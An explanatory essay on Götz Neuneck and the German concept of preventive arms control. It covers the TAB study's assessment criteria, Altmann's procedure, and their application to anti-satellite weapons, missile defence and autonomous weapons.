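# Götz Neuneck and preventive arms control: judging new weapons technologies before they are deployed

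## What preventive arms control is and where the idea came from

Preventive arms control is arms control applied to a weapon or military technology before armed forces introduce it. Researchers examine the technology while engineers are still developing or testing it, and if they find it dangerous, states agree on limits. German natural scientists and political scientists worked out the idea in the 1990s, among them the physicist Götz Neuneck of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy at the University of Hamburg (IFSH).

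Preventive arms control grew out of disappointment with the arms control of the Cold War. The member of parliament Olaf Feldmann said in 1994 that negotiations usually limped along behind the weapons programmes. Petermann, Socher and Wennrich (1997), in *Präventive Rüstungskontrolle bei Neuen Technologien*, quote him and add that governments made up for the limits they had accepted by switching to weapons outside the agreements and by drawing on new technology. For example, in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of launchers for their long-range missiles but did not limit the number of warheads. They then competed by fitting each missile with more warheads, each with its own target. Petermann and his co-authors suggest that the negotiators left this gap deliberately. The two states first made deep cuts in warheads as well as launchers under the START treaty of 1991.

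### The security dilemma and the qualitative arms race

Arms control usually means limits that states agree to place on their weapons and forces. These limits are meant to make war less likely, make it less destructive if it happens, and save money. Because these goals can conflict, Altmann (2026), in *Military technology assessment and preventive arms control*, puts avoiding war first. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist in Dortmund, belongs to the same German school as Neuneck.

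States need such agreements because no authority above them can license dangerous technologies, inspect factories and prosecute offenders, as a government can within its own country. Each state therefore keeps armed forces in case it is attacked. Its neighbours cannot be sure that these forces will stay defensive, so they arm too, and all of them end up less secure even though each acted for its own security. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, a term Altmann takes from John Herz, who described it in 1950. One way out is for states to limit their arms by mutual agreement.

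The dilemma applies to the quality of weapons as much as to their quantity. The Cold War was largely a qualitative arms race, a competition to have better weapons rather than more of them. Neuneck (2002), in *Die Rolle der Naturwissenschaft*, lists seventeen steps in nuclear weapons and their carriers, with the year in which each superpower took them. The Americans exploded their first atomic bomb in 1945 and the Soviets in 1949; the Soviets tested an intercontinental missile in 1957 and the Americans in 1958. The Americans deployed missiles with multiple warheads in 1970 and the Soviets in 1975. In fifteen of the seventeen cases the slower side caught up within eight years, so a technical lead gave a few years of advantage before both sides faced the new weapon. The exceptions were nuclear artillery, which took the Soviet Union 26 years, and the stealth bomber, for which Neuneck enters only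 question marks. Altmann quotes the American physicist Herbert York, who observed in 1970 that his country's military power was steadily growing while its security was rapidly shrinking, and that the same was happening in the Soviet Union.

According to Petermann and colleagues, new weapons upset the balance of terror when they made a surprise attack more rewarding or arms control harder. More accurate missiles had this effect. Missile defences could have it too, although governments justified them as purely defensive. A shield too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the missiles an enemy had left after being struck first, which gives the shield's owner a reason to strike first in a crisis. Arms controllers call a situation stable when no side gains by striking first or by rushing to build up its forces. Petermann and colleagues concede that technology was only one cause among others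 and that some advances, such as better reconnaissance and more reliable weapons, had a calming effect, but they judge that innovation overall made the balance less stable.

### What the term covers

*Vorbeugende Rüstungskontrolle*, a volume edited by Neuneck and his Hamburg colleague Reinhard Mutz in 2000, defines preventive arms control as measures that limit, interrupt or end the relevant research and development, forbid military operations relying on weapons made from the results, or do both. The option of forbidding military use matters a good deal in practice because many technologies are dual-use, meaning they serve both civilian and military purposes. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left the American atomic bomb project before its completion, gave the example of the laser, which can blind soldiers or repair eyes. A state can renounce blinding laser weapons while continuing the laser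 research that eye surgery needs.

Petermann and colleagues derive the concept from a distinction between quantitative arms control, which works with parity and numerical ceilings, and qualitative arms control, which removes particular military options that the parties consider undesirable. They treat preventive arms control as a form of qualitative arms control that starts early. Their definition is broader than Neuneck and Mutz's, since it covers monitoring militarily relevant technologies and assessing them politically, as well as any limits that follow. By this definition, a parliament that only asks for regular reports on weapons research is already practising a modest form of preventive arms control.

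Preventive arms control is easily confused with classical arms control, disarmament and export control. Classical arms control, according to IFSH's *Jahresbericht 2001*, regulates the possession, acquisition and use of weapons, and largely leaves out the research, development and testing that come earlier. Disarmament gets rid of weapons that states already own. Feldmann argued for prevention on the grounds that weapons never built do not have to be scrapped, and that the money saved could go into international security. Under export control, a supplier refuses to sell a technology to certain buyers but may go on developing and deploying it at home. Preventive arms control would bind the developers themselves, which demands much more of the technically leading states.

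A weapon passes through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and states can in principle intervene at any of these stages. Petermann and colleagues reviewed the treaties between Washington and Moscow and found no attempt to stop research directly, even where the preventive intention was plain. The parties restricted testing, production or deployment, and occasionally development. The researchers consider testing a useful stage to restrict, because engineers who cannot test find it hard to perfect components and assemble them into a working system. A complete ban on a type of weapon also discourages research into it. Petermann and colleagues warn that limits on research and development are certain to raise problems in verifying that other parties comply, but they do not consider these problems insoluble.

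They are also cautious about whose research a state should intervene in. Their main target is publicly funded, declared military research, where politicians have both the right and the duty to intervene. The concept also covers private civilian research with military potential, but there freedom of research and the rights of third parties constrain the state. It can observe, set incentives and send political signals, but it can prohibit research only within narrow limits.

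### The German tradition

The scientists who took up this idea were following an older tradition of speaking out publicly. In the Göttingen declaration of 1957, eighteen natural scientists, led by the physicists Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and Werner Heisenberg, called on the Federal Republic to renounce nuclear weapons and refused to take any part in making, testing or using them. Neuneck regards the declaration as the foundation for German scientists' later work on nuclear disarmament and arms control. However, it dealt only with nuclear weapons and the Federal Republic, and offered no method for judging future weapons.

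The protests of the 1980s against new intermediate-range missiles brought the subject closer to research. Twenty-three scientists and physicians warned in the Mainz appeal of 1983 about the consequences of a nuclear war in Europe and about new weapons technologies that were speeding up the arms race. They wrote that some scientists had let others misuse their expertise for weapons of mass destruction, while other scientists had kept silent. A few physicists in the movement then made research on the subject their profession. In *Germany*, a short history from 2002, Altmann dates the start of this work to 1984, when the Volkswagen Foundation began to pay fellowships. From 1988 the foundation supported groups in Darmstadt, Bochum and Hamburg, which worked on topics such as sensors for monitoring military vehicles and mathematical models of stability. In 1996 these groups founded FONAS, a research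 association for science, disarmament and international security. At IFSH, a project of the late 1980s on military expert systems and artificial intelligence already included a plan for a catalogue of criteria for assessing new systems.

The German parliament commissioned the first systematic study of the idea. In spring 1993, at the suggestion of the subcommittee on disarmament and arms control, the Bundestag's research committee asked TAB, the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag, for criteria for evaluating and deciding on new armaments technologies. TAB first examined whether the project was feasible, holding a workshop with experts and members of parliament in May 1993 and collecting short expert papers. The Bundestag let the main phase begin in August 1994. TAB was to study how politicians could recognise a technology's troublesome consequences early and judge them,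 and which institutions and procedures, at home and internationally, could contain the risks. The results appeared in 1997 as a book by Petermann, Socher and Wennrich, subtitled "Utopia or necessity?". Its six dimensions for judging a technology became a reference point for later German work.

TAB involved people from outside peace research. In the main phase, seven institutions supplied expert reports, including IFSH and a Fraunhofer institute that forecasts technical trends. Egon Bahr, a former director of IFSH, served on the advisory board with a retired general and a research manager from Daimler-Benz. The authors accepted that the armed forces needed modern equipment, wanted to protect industrial secrets and competitiveness, and noted that the United States, France and Britain treated technological superiority as a core of their security policy. This made the concept more respectable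 but rather less radical. The authors conceded that it might not address the most urgent current problems, and that it would lack a foundation without openness and confidence between states.

Neuneck wrote for the study. Its bibliography lists two IFSH reports he co-wrote: a 1994 report with Mutz on experience with qualitative arms control, and a 1995 report with Mutz and J. Wallner on the aims and tasks of preventive arms control. Petermann and colleagues rely heavily on both, taking much of their review of existing treaties from the 1994 report and the distinction between quantitative and qualitative arms control from the 1995 one. Kumst, in *The Case for Preventive Arms Control*, places the origin of the concept in the late 1990s, but the dates of these reports put it some years earlier.

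Federal funding for peace research had meanwhile stopped, and it resumed only after the 1998 election. Altmann reports that five linked projects on preventive arms control were among the first to benefit, though they lasted little more than a year. IFSH worked with groups in Bochum, Dortmund and Darmstadt, and was responsible for the framework project on methods, criteria and concepts and for a case study of missile defence. The first results appeared in 2001 as a dossier of the journal *Wissenschaft und Frieden*. Neuneck cites it under the names of Christian Mölling, a social scientist at IFSH, and himself, while Altmann cites it as the work of Altmann and others, which reflects how collective the work was. Drawing on the dossier, Kumst describes national boards of scientists from several disciplines who would monitor civilian and military research, identify potential weapons and assess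 their consequences before the armed forces had grown attached to them. The physicists' own society also included an invited talk on the concept, Neuneck's *Präventive Rüstungskontrolle* (2001), in its Hamburg conference in March 2001.

### Neuneck's part and the essay of 2002

Neuneck has belonged to most of the institutions in this history. After completing a physics degree in Düsseldorf in 1984, he joined the Max Planck Society group in Starnberg run by Horst Afheldt and Weizsäcker, the initiator of the Göttingen declaration. He took a doctorate in mathematics at Hamburg and became a researcher at IFSH under Bahr, as IFSH's *Prof. Dr. Götz Neuneck* records. He sits on the council of the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from East and West have discussed the dangers of nuclear weapons since the 1950s, and chairs the board of the Federation of German Scientists (VDW). Nuclear disarmament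 and arms control were also the federation's leading concerns when it was founded, according to VDW (2019).

Preventive arms control was not Neuneck's invention. Feldmann was using the term in 1994, the six dimensions come from the TAB study, and Neuneck wrote his conceptual work of these years with co-authors. The definition of 2000 may also have older and more collective roots, since the volume's title, as Dickow, Hansel and Mutschler cite it, is nearly the same as that of the 1995 IFSH report. Neuneck's own contribution is easier to see in the essay he published alone in 2002 in the journal *PROKLA*, whose full title calls natural science the servant of two masters. One is the military, and the other is the public, for whom scientists have worked on arms control.

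A security dilemma requires at least two parties that fear each other, but after the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had no competitor of its own rank. It still paid for about two thirds of the world's military research and development, and its 2003 defence budget of 396 billion dollars equalled those of the next fifteen states combined. In the essay, Neuneck calls this a "virtual" arms race, in which the opponent is a projection of America's own abilities. American planners assume that future opponents will soon have the technology the United States has now, and conclude that they must prepare the next generation at once. His example is information warfare. Washington warned that others might attack computer networks, and at the same time began building its own forces around global networks and developing new options for attack.

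Neuneck infers the thesis from budgets, speeches and strategy papers. One objection comes from the same essay, where he argues that civilian companies increasingly produce the decisive technologies and that knowledge and specialists spread with them. If he is right, planners have some reason to expect others to catch up. He also thought that Russia, China and some European states could take up parts of the American programme, and he admits that conventional aircraft still cost far more than the new technologies. The thesis is strongest as an account of timing, because a state that arms against its own next invention never reaches a point where it can stop.

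From this he concludes that scientists have a duty to warn. At the beginning of the nuclear age, politicians could hardly judge the facts about the new weapons or their consequences, so those who understood them had to speak up. Neuneck thinks the same holds for nanotechnology, very small aircraft and high-energy lasers. He wants scientists to observe and analyse such developments and work out both limits and means of verification, which he regards as the proper task of FONAS. He quotes Rotblat and the German Physical Society, who held much the same view of the duty to warn early. Warning alone has a mixed record. In the Franck report, scientists warned the American government of a coming arms race before Hiroshima, but it still used the bombs. Neuneck writes that by 2002 researchers had devised instruments of early warning for the new weapons, but governments were paying them little attention.

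## The criteria and the steps of an assessment

The German school drew up lists of criteria for identifying the dangers of future weapons, and an assessment procedure that begins with the physics of a technology and ends with a proposal for how governments could limit it. In the TAB study, Petermann and colleagues list six criteria, which they call dimensions. Altmann described the procedure in 2008 and restated it in 2026 with a longer list of criteria.

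### The six dimensions of the TAB study

Petermann and colleagues illustrate their dimensions almost entirely with dangerous technologies, so most of the harmless examples below are not theirs.

*Treaties and confidence-building.* Researchers ask whether a technology endangers existing arms control treaties, treaties that states are seeking, or the measures states use to build confidence in each other. The main worry is technology that lets states offset a limit on numbers with better weapons, as multiple warheads did after the 1972 freeze on launchers. TAB therefore wants treaty texts that also cover continuing improvements. A reconnaissance satellite would pass, since the superpowers used such satellites to check each other's compliance with agreements.

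The stability criterion flags technologies that make attack and rapid action so effective that striking first brings an advantage. Petermann and colleagues also object to technologies that spread unevenly and leave one side clearly superior. Ballistic missiles fail the criterion because they are quick to launch, easy to hide and hard to stop, which makes them suitable for opening a surprise attack. Satellites that detect missile launches meet it, because a government that trusts its warning system has less reason to fire first. According to the study, the criterion had lost most of its function in Europe with the end of the Cold War and still applied mainly to regions with two hostile camps. That judgement has become much harder to defend since Russia invaded Ukraine.

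*A new qualitative arms race.* Here researchers look for measures that provoke countermeasures. Examples in the study include missiles and missile defence, armour and armour-piercing weapons, stealth aircraft and the sensors that find them, and electronic warfare and the protection against it. Soldiers can protect their eyes from blinding lasers, for example, with filters that block certain frequencies, and developers were already working on lasers with several frequencies to get past them. A lock that stops unauthorised people from firing a weapon would pass this test, because no opponent has to respond to it.

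One criterion is humanitarian law, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbids disproportionate harm to civilians. Petermann and colleagues argue that research must stop if it leads to weapons that the law forbids or that states ought to outlaw on humanitarian grounds. Where the law is unclear, they want ethical judgement to decide. Fuel-air explosives, which ignite a cloud of fuel, are a clear candidate for a ban because their effect can come close to that of weapons of mass destruction. More accurate guidance would meet the criterion if it allowed an attacker to use a smaller warhead and kill fewer bystanders.

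*Proliferation.* An assessment considers whether more states or armed groups could acquire the technology, and what they could do with it. In the mid-1990s, analysts expected up to thirty states to own powerful observation satellites by the turn of the century. Those states could use the images to select targets, in the worst case for weapons of mass destruction. A weapon that depends on a large space programme would meet this criterion for some years, because few states could copy it. Petermann and colleagues prefer agreements that include the recipients to one-sided restrictions by suppliers, and they would accept some proliferation where a ban would deny developing countries technology they need.

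*Dual use in research and development.* When a government funds research for civilian and military purposes at once, its aims become less clear. It is then harder to identify the point where the civilian and military products diverge and politicians could still decide whether to continue. The American Technology Reinvestment Project, which promoted dual-use technologies in the 1990s, would raise this concern. Research on a better tank gun would not, because its purpose is obvious. The gun is hardly less dangerous for that, but this dimension measures how well politicians can control research, while the other five concern harm. Some critics wanted governments to avoid dual-use programmes altogether. The TAB report calls this position consistent but unrealistic, and calls instead for enough openness that politicians know where the research is heading.

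Petermann and colleagues intended the six dimensions to organize the debate and to make participants state their assumptions and justify the weight they give to each dimension. They did not expect the dimensions to yield a verdict by themselves. They also expected arms control to compete with security, research and industrial policy when politicians decide.

### Altmann's longer list

Altmann (2017), in *New Military Technology, International Security and Preventive Arms Control*, arranges nine criteria in three groups. One group, on arms control and international law, contains the TAB study's criteria on treaties and humanitarian law, to which Altmann adds that a technology should not be useful for weapons of mass destruction. Another, on stability, covers destabilisation, arms races and proliferation. The remaining group, which has no counterpart in the TAB study, covers dangers to people,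 the environment and sustainable development, to social and political systems, and to infrastructure.

The criterion on weapons of mass destruction overlaps with existing treaties, which ban biological and chemical weapons. It is still useful for assessing techniques that come long before a weapon. For example, a new method of editing genes breaks no treaty, but researchers can ask how a weapons programme would use it.

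The protection of people and the environment widens the assessment further. In *Technology, Arms Control and World Order*, Altmann (2020) asks whether a technology could cause problems for humans, the environment or society even outside war. All the harm in the TAB list comes from fighting, preparing to fight or the spread of weapons, so a weapons test that damages civilian property in peacetime has no obvious place there.

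Altmann also drops dual use as a criterion. Researchers consider civilian uses later in his procedure, when they design a limit and decide how much civilian activity it should cover. This seems better, since a civilian use makes a technology harder to restrict but is not a reason to object to it. Altmann similarly treats confidence-building as one of the measures researchers can propose, whereas the TAB study treats it as something a technology may endanger.

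### The four steps

Altmann's procedure begins with a scientific and technical analysis. Researchers work out what properties a technology would have, how a weapon's effect would travel and what it would do to the target. In 1987 the American Physical Society did this for the beam weapons that President Reagan hoped to use in space against nuclear missiles. It found that crucial parts of the system would have to improve by several orders of magnitude, and that space weapons would threaten satellites, including other space weapons. Altmann considers the study one of the important reasons the United States turned away from beam weapons in the following years.

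An analysis of this kind can come too early, when nobody knows enough about what the technology will do, or too late, when investments, plans and compromises have made the project hard to redirect. Petermann and colleagues add that weapons often arise from combinations that nobody planned. The modern cruise missile became possible when engineers combined miniature electronics, better engines and navigation by the shape of the terrain. Research on the neutron bomb was originally meant to produce a warhead for missile defence. The TAB report recommends acting once a technology has taken clear enough shape for an informed opinion, but concedes that this moment differs from case to case.

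Someone therefore has to watch the whole field continuously. For the TAB study, a Fraunhofer institute sorted more than 700 technologies and condensed them to 400. It then identified 19 fields in which many of the technologies might have a direct link to weapons. These included fields as broad as materials, electronics, software and biotechnology, so the survey narrowed the search only a little.

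Next, researchers study how armed forces would probably use the technology. Altmann wants them to consider likely targets, unusual uses and collateral damage. Researchers cannot answer these questions with physics, so Petermann and colleagues suggest reading strategy papers and military plans. They reason that a technology's consequences depend on how politicians and officers decide to use it.

Researchers apply the criteria only after completing the earlier steps. If the result is negative, the last step is to develop options for limits. In Altmann's 2017 version, they choose the stage at which a limit should apply, consider legitimate uses and devise verification methods. Ideally, states take up the proposal and negotiate a treaty.

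Verification belongs to this last step because it tests the proposed limit. Whether inspectors can find a weapon does not change how dangerous it is. If a limit cannot be verified, the researchers keep their finding against the weapon and look for another limit. They might replace a ban on possession, which requires searches of depots, with a ban on flight tests, which other states can observe from abroad.

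Reliable checks are necessary because without them a state will suspect others of cheating, which gives it a motive to cheat too. Armed forces, however, want to hide their plans and weak points. Altmann notes that satellites can detect large objects such as missile sites, while limits on smaller systems require inspections in barracks, laboratories and firms. Proposed limits on autonomous weapons would be even harder to check, since nobody can see from outside whether a machine or an operator chooses the target.

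### Whether one bad mark is enough

Altmann holds that a negative finding under a single criterion is enough to require a search for limits. Such a finding does not amount to a ban, because researchers may find no limit worth proposing, and governments may reject any they do propose.

A new missile might comply with humanitarian law and not spread to other states, yet still tempt its owner to strike first in a crisis. Without the rule, researchers could average its scores, and the good ones would hide a danger that could lead to nuclear war.

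But the rule excludes very little. Almost any effective weapon gives an opponent some reason to respond, and successful weapons tend to spread. Altmann expects some bad answers for the new technologies he lists, among them hypersonic missiles, cyber warfare, synthetic biology, military artificial intelligence and quantum technology. If he had kept dual use as a criterion, the rule would cover most of modern engineering, since Petermann and colleagues found that nearly all civilian technologies are militarily relevant. The rule helps researchers avoid overlooking a danger, but a small research community cannot use it to decide which weapon to study first.

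Criteria can also conflict. As strategic missiles became more accurate, designers could give them smaller warheads, a humanitarian improvement because it reduced the harm to people near the target. But the accuracy also endangered stability, because the missiles could now destroy hardened targets such as an enemy's missiles in their silos. Altmann's principle that avoiding war comes first would count against the missiles, but he states it for the goals of arms control in general, and neither list ranks its criteria or sets a minimum probability for a danger to count. Two panels could apply the same list to the same weapon and disagree, but they would at least have to show which weights they disagree about, and the TAB authors hoped for little more than that.

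### A worked example: space weapons and missile defence

Neuneck most recently wrote about a new weapons technology in his chapter on space in *AI, Space, Nuclear Risks and Arms Control* by Fella, Bumeder and colleagues (2026), a collection of papers from a Sino-German conference. He doesn't use the lists of criteria or the four steps there, but the chapter covers technical analysis, military uses, dangers and proposed limits, so this report sorts his points under them below.

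The chapter covers anti-satellite weapons and interceptors that a state would station in orbit to shoot down missiles. The United States, Russia, China and India have destroyed their own satellites in tests. Space-based interceptors are part of Golden Dome, the missile defence that President Trump ordered in January 2025. That May, he announced 25 billion dollars for a system with interceptors and sensors on land, at sea and in space. Neuneck considers the plan overambitious and unfeasible.

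**Technical analysis.** Satellites are lightly built and move so fast that a collision is enough to destroy them. Their regular orbits also make them easy to track. According to Neuneck, a satellite passing overhead is therefore easier to hit than an incoming warhead, whose path the defenders do not know in advance. He concludes that every ground-based defence that reaches into space is also a potential weapon against satellites in low orbits, which he thinks people often overlook. He names the systems of the United States, Russia, China and India, and the SM-3 interceptors that NATO has stationed in Europe. In his view, interceptors in orbit could also attack much higher satellites, including those for early warning, communication and navigation.

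Golden Dome could be able to destroy other states' satellites even if it failed to protect the United States from missiles, because satellites are easier targets. Altmann cites independent experts who estimate that Israel stopped only 80 to 85 percent of Iran's conventional missiles in 2024, and a similar rate against nuclear missiles would leave cities in ruins.

**Likely military uses.** Nearly 16,000 satellites, working and defunct, orbit the Earth, and armed forces use about 20 to 25 percent of all satellites. These satellites provide reconnaissance and communication and help guide drones and cruise missiles, so an enemy has good reason to attack them. No state has yet destroyed another's satellite with an anti-satellite weapon, but states have jammed or faked satellite signals in several conflicts.

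**Evaluation.** The most serious finding concerns stability. Early-warning satellites can give the first sign of a nuclear attack, and the United States and Russia both keep the option of launching their missiles on such a warning. A government that suddenly lost these satellites might believe that a nuclear strike was beginning and retaliate. Conventional war can also affect early-warning systems, as Neuneck illustrates with Ukrainian attacks on two Russian early-warning sites. Altmann similarly warned in 2020 that a widespread build-up of anti-satellite weapons could create fears of a first strike and incentives to pre-empt it.

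An arms race is also likely. Neuneck expects Russia and China to respond to space-based interceptors by speeding up work on stealth and on their own means of attacking satellites. Altmann reports that both countries have already worked on hypersonic gliders to get around American missile defences. Anti-satellite technology is also spreading. Besides the four states that have carried out destructive tests, Neuneck lists Australia, France, Japan, Iran, the two Koreas and Britain as developing technologies to disrupt or destroy satellites.

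The result under the treaty criterion is mixed. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to station weapons of mass destruction in space but does not forbid conventional ones, so a conventional interceptor in orbit would not violate it. But such weapons would endanger the satellites that states need to verify nuclear agreements. Neuneck does not assess the weapons under humanitarian law, although many satellites serve both civilians and soldiers.

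Debris from anti-satellite tests falls under Altmann's criterion on people and the environment. The tests have produced 6,851 pieces large enough to track, and 2,920 of them are still in orbit. The International Space Station has had to change course several times to avoid debris. But an accidental collision between an American and a Russian communications satellite in 2009 also left about 100,000 pieces, about 2,200 of which are now catalogued. Neuneck cites an estimate that operators may add up to 100,000 satellites within a decade. A ban on tests would therefore solve only part of the debris problem, and the danger of nuclear war is a stronger argument against the weapons.

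To limit space weapons, Neuneck wants states to prohibit the deployment of space-based interceptors and to conclude a binding ban on anti-satellite tests. In the foreword, the volume's editor, Niels Hegewisch, describes the proposed test ban as a ban on kinetic tests, which destroy a satellite by impact. This narrower ban would still allow tests of lasers and jammers. Neuneck also proposes keep-out zones around strategically important satellites, or a promise not to attack them, and asks the five recognised nuclear powers to exchange lists of the early-warning satellites essential to nuclear deterrence. He wants states with missile defences to declare that they will not use them against satellites.

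These limits differ in how well other states could verify them. Neuneck points out that space is transparent and that satellites are fairly easy to track from the ground, although the leading space powers own most of the equipment. Debris reveals a destructive test. A ban on deployment is harder to verify, because a small manoeuvrable satellite can serve as a weapon by ramming another. Russia and China proposed a treaty against weapons in space in 2008 and revised it in 2014. Critics objected that it lacked an adequate definition of a space weapon, was difficult to verify and left out weapons launched from the ground. Neuneck concedes that these objections may be justified, but complains that Western states have offered hardly any serious proposals of their own.

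Keep-out zones would help most against satellites that approach their target slowly. They would give little warning of a rocket from the ground, since Altmann estimates that an attacker would need anywhere from minutes to hours, depending on the orbit and the method. Before a war, nobody could verify the promise not to use missile defences against satellites, and the interceptors would remain just as capable of attacking them.

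## Robots, autonomous weapons and AI

Armed robots can be small, cheap and numerous, unlike interceptors in orbit, which are few and which other states can track from the ground. Much of the danger from these robots lies in their software. Neuneck discussed them in a 2014 chapter of *The Future of Arms Control* by Bailes, Browne and colleagues, a volume of conference papers from the Heinrich Böll Foundation and IFSH. He asked whether states could regulate uncrewed systems, which were then mostly drones steered by remote pilots.

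### Neuneck on drones

Drones had already spread. Neuneck cites estimates that 80 countries owned them and 50 had development programmes. A state could buy a system, convert a crewed aircraft or build a drone from parts on the world market. Only the United States, Britain and Israel had used armed drones, but he expected others to copy them, and they did. Grünwald and Kehl (2020), in *Autonome Waffensysteme*, TAB's report to the Bundestag on autonomous weapons, put the number of states with advanced armed drones at thirty or more, ten of which had used them in combat. The CIA carried out about 370 drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2013. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism estimated that these killed between 2,548 and 3,549 people, of whom 411 to 890 were civilians. Neuneck thought the United States was creating a norm that allowed states to strike first at people planning attacks.

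In 2014 armed drones could take off and land automatically, but their operators still searched for targets, identified them and decided to fire. Neuneck expected better processors and algorithms to take over some or all of these tasks. In November 2012 the Pentagon had issued a directive on autonomy that required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Neuneck calls this criterion weak because everything depends on how one interprets it.

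Neuneck's proposals mostly extend existing agreements. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe set ceilings for five categories of heavy weapons, and he wanted its successor to cover drones and other robots too. He also wanted states to report uncrewed systems to the UN arms register and to apply the Arms Trade Treaty to them. Export controls on missile technology already covered drones able to carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, but many of the drones he describes carry far less. These measures all apply to weapons that already exist, but he also proposed that the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe meet once a year to discuss military research that could affect stability.

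Neuneck doubted that states would agree to ban uncrewed systems altogether, because the technology had spread too far and a ban would be hard to verify. But he ended the chapter hoping that they would prohibit fully autonomous combat systems. These were the more promising target for preventive arms control because no armed force had one yet. Pugwash was meanwhile working with a UNESCO commission on principles for the use of drones. Fella and Bumeder wrote the chapter on AI in the 2026 conference volume that contains Neuneck's chapter on space.

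### Where autonomy begins

States first discussed a ban on autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. Wegmann (2014) reviewed the meeting for Neuneck's research group at IFSH in *Autonomie unbemannter Waffensysteme*. The paper lists Neuneck as the group's contact, not as an author.

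Delegates from 87 states could not agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Wegmann sets out several definitions, and the choice between them determines which weapons a treaty would cover. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Phalanx gun on American warships comes close to this, because it finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles by itself. The British defence ministry used a much stricter definition, which required a machine to understand a situation as well as a human does. The roboticist Noel Sharkey objected that no such machine existed or was in sight. A ban using the British definition would therefore not have covered any weapon that engineers could build at the time.

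A very broad definition causes the opposite problem. TAB's *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020), a four-page summary of the report by Grünwald and Kehl, points out that if autonomy means only acting without constant supervision, a landmine is autonomous. Automatic, automated and autonomous systems lie on a continuum, and any line drawn between them can be disputed. Grünwald and Kehl add that governments tend to favour definitions that suit their interests.

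The two researchers describe an autonomous weapon, without strictly defining it, as one that carries out its task with little or no human control and can respond purposefully to unforeseen events in a complex, changing environment. By this standard, no autonomous weapons existed in 2020, although some weapons came close. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the 1990s, searches an area for radar signals and crashes into their source. The British Brimstone missile compares what it detects with stored target signatures. The Pentagon's definition of uncrewed vehicles, which Neuneck used in 2014, excludes missiles, so a treaty based on it would not cover Brimstone.

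Many campaigners and some governments prefer to define the human role instead of the machine. Under their concept of meaningful human control, an attack is permissible only if the operator has adequate information about its purpose, effects and context, a person deliberately starts it, and those responsible can be held to account. The United States rejects the concept because it thinks less human involvement sometimes makes an attack faster and more precise. Defining the human role spares negotiators from having to classify every weapon, but it makes compliance harder to check because an outsider cannot easily tell how much an operator knew when launching an attack.

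### The criteria applied to autonomous weapons

Armed forces want autonomous weapons mainly because they need no radio link to a base and react without waiting for a human decision. This speed is also the main threat to stability. If both sides rely on such weapons in a crisis, the weapons may react to each other faster than people can follow, and fighting may escalate before any government has decided that it should. Analysts call this a "flash war". A government that fears one may be tempted to strike first.

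Grünwald and Kehl also present arguments in favor of autonomous systems. Autonomous reconnaissance could give leaders more information and more time to think, and the threat of an automatic counterattack could deter an aggressor. The first argument supports only unarmed systems. Automatic retaliation is dangerous because, as the researchers themselves note, a technical fault could set it off and nobody would be able to stop it.

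They also describe a threat to nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. Autonomous vehicles might one day find missile silos or nuclear-armed submarines, wait nearby undetected and destroy them all at once on command. TAB notes that fear of such a plan alone could undermine stability. This scenario is hypothetical, but preventive arms control is meant to address dangers at this stage.

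A related worry is that governments will go to war more readily if they risk fewer of their own soldiers. This is most plausible when a strong state attacks a weak one, since an attacker would still have to fear retaliation from an equal.

In his 2014 chapter, Neuneck argued that autonomous weapons could not tell civilians from combatants or recognise that a soldier was wounded or trying to surrender. He also cited the American roboticist Ron Arkin, who expected machines to observe and identify targets better than soldiers do and thought programmers could build ethical rules into them. Supporters of autonomous weapons add that machines do not kill out of fear or revenge.

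Grünwald and Kehl thought recognising objects was a smaller problem for machines than identifying lawful targets. Whether a person is a lawful target depends on the situation and the person's intentions, and a machine would have to interpret both. Proportionality requires an attacker to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, which have no common measure. They doubted that software would be able to make either judgment in the foreseeable future. They thought software was more likely to satisfy the duty of precaution, which requires an attacker to choose the means that harms civilians least.

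Arkin's case is stronger for some targets than for others. A weapon that attacks only radar stations does not have to assess anyone's intentions, though it may still have to account for people living nearby. A weapon that targets people has to make the hardest judgements in every attack. AI has also improved a great deal since 2020, which weakens objections based on what software cannot do. Critics also argue that killing people through a purely technical process violates their dignity, however accurate the machine is.

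Civilian technology can help autonomous weapons spread cheaply. Companies develop most of the relevant software for civilian customers, AI researchers often publish their code with their papers, and anyone can send a program abroad electronically without going through customs. Powerful autonomous weapons with long range and heavy payloads will still require a lot of money and time, so Grünwald and Kehl expect weaker states and armed groups to adapt civilian products into smaller weapons. They are less sure that terrorists will do this, because terrorists can achieve similar effects by much simpler means.

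In 2020 the researchers saw an arms race beginning between the United States and China, with Russia trying to catch up. They also feared new competition between India and Pakistan and between the two Koreas. Each government can justify its programme by citing a breakthrough its rival might make. In 2002 Neuneck described the United States as racing against a projection of its own abilities. In this race the competitors are real, which makes it harder for any of them to stop alone.

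Autonomous weapons do badly on all four criteria, and under Altmann's rule doing badly on one would be enough to start a search for limits. The finding on stability matters most because it would hold even if the weapons obeyed humanitarian law perfectly. Even if more capable software reduced the number of mistaken attacks, it would not slow the fighting.

### The limits proposed in the TAB report

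Grünwald and Kehl consider three kinds of limit: confidence-building, export control, and binding rules or a ban. They count rules that scientists set for themselves as confidence-building, the least demanding kind. Their model is the 1975 Asilomar conference, which produced guidelines for the risks of genetic engineering. AI researchers followed this example in 2017 with 23 principles, one of which calls for avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Such principles can influence researchers but do not bind governments.

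States already restrict exports of armed drones and of certain systems for controlling swarms. The researchers do not expect export control to contain autonomous weapons, because much of the technology is civilian and much of it is software. Export control also discriminates against the countries it excludes, which gives them a reason to get the goods in other ways. A more modest proposal is to monitor exports worldwide, modelled on the Australia Group, an informal association of states that watches trade in materials for chemical and biological weapons. This might reveal which states were trying to build or buy autonomous weapons. To limit misuse by private individuals, governments could restrict sales of dangerous small drones, register them and require a licence to fly certain types.

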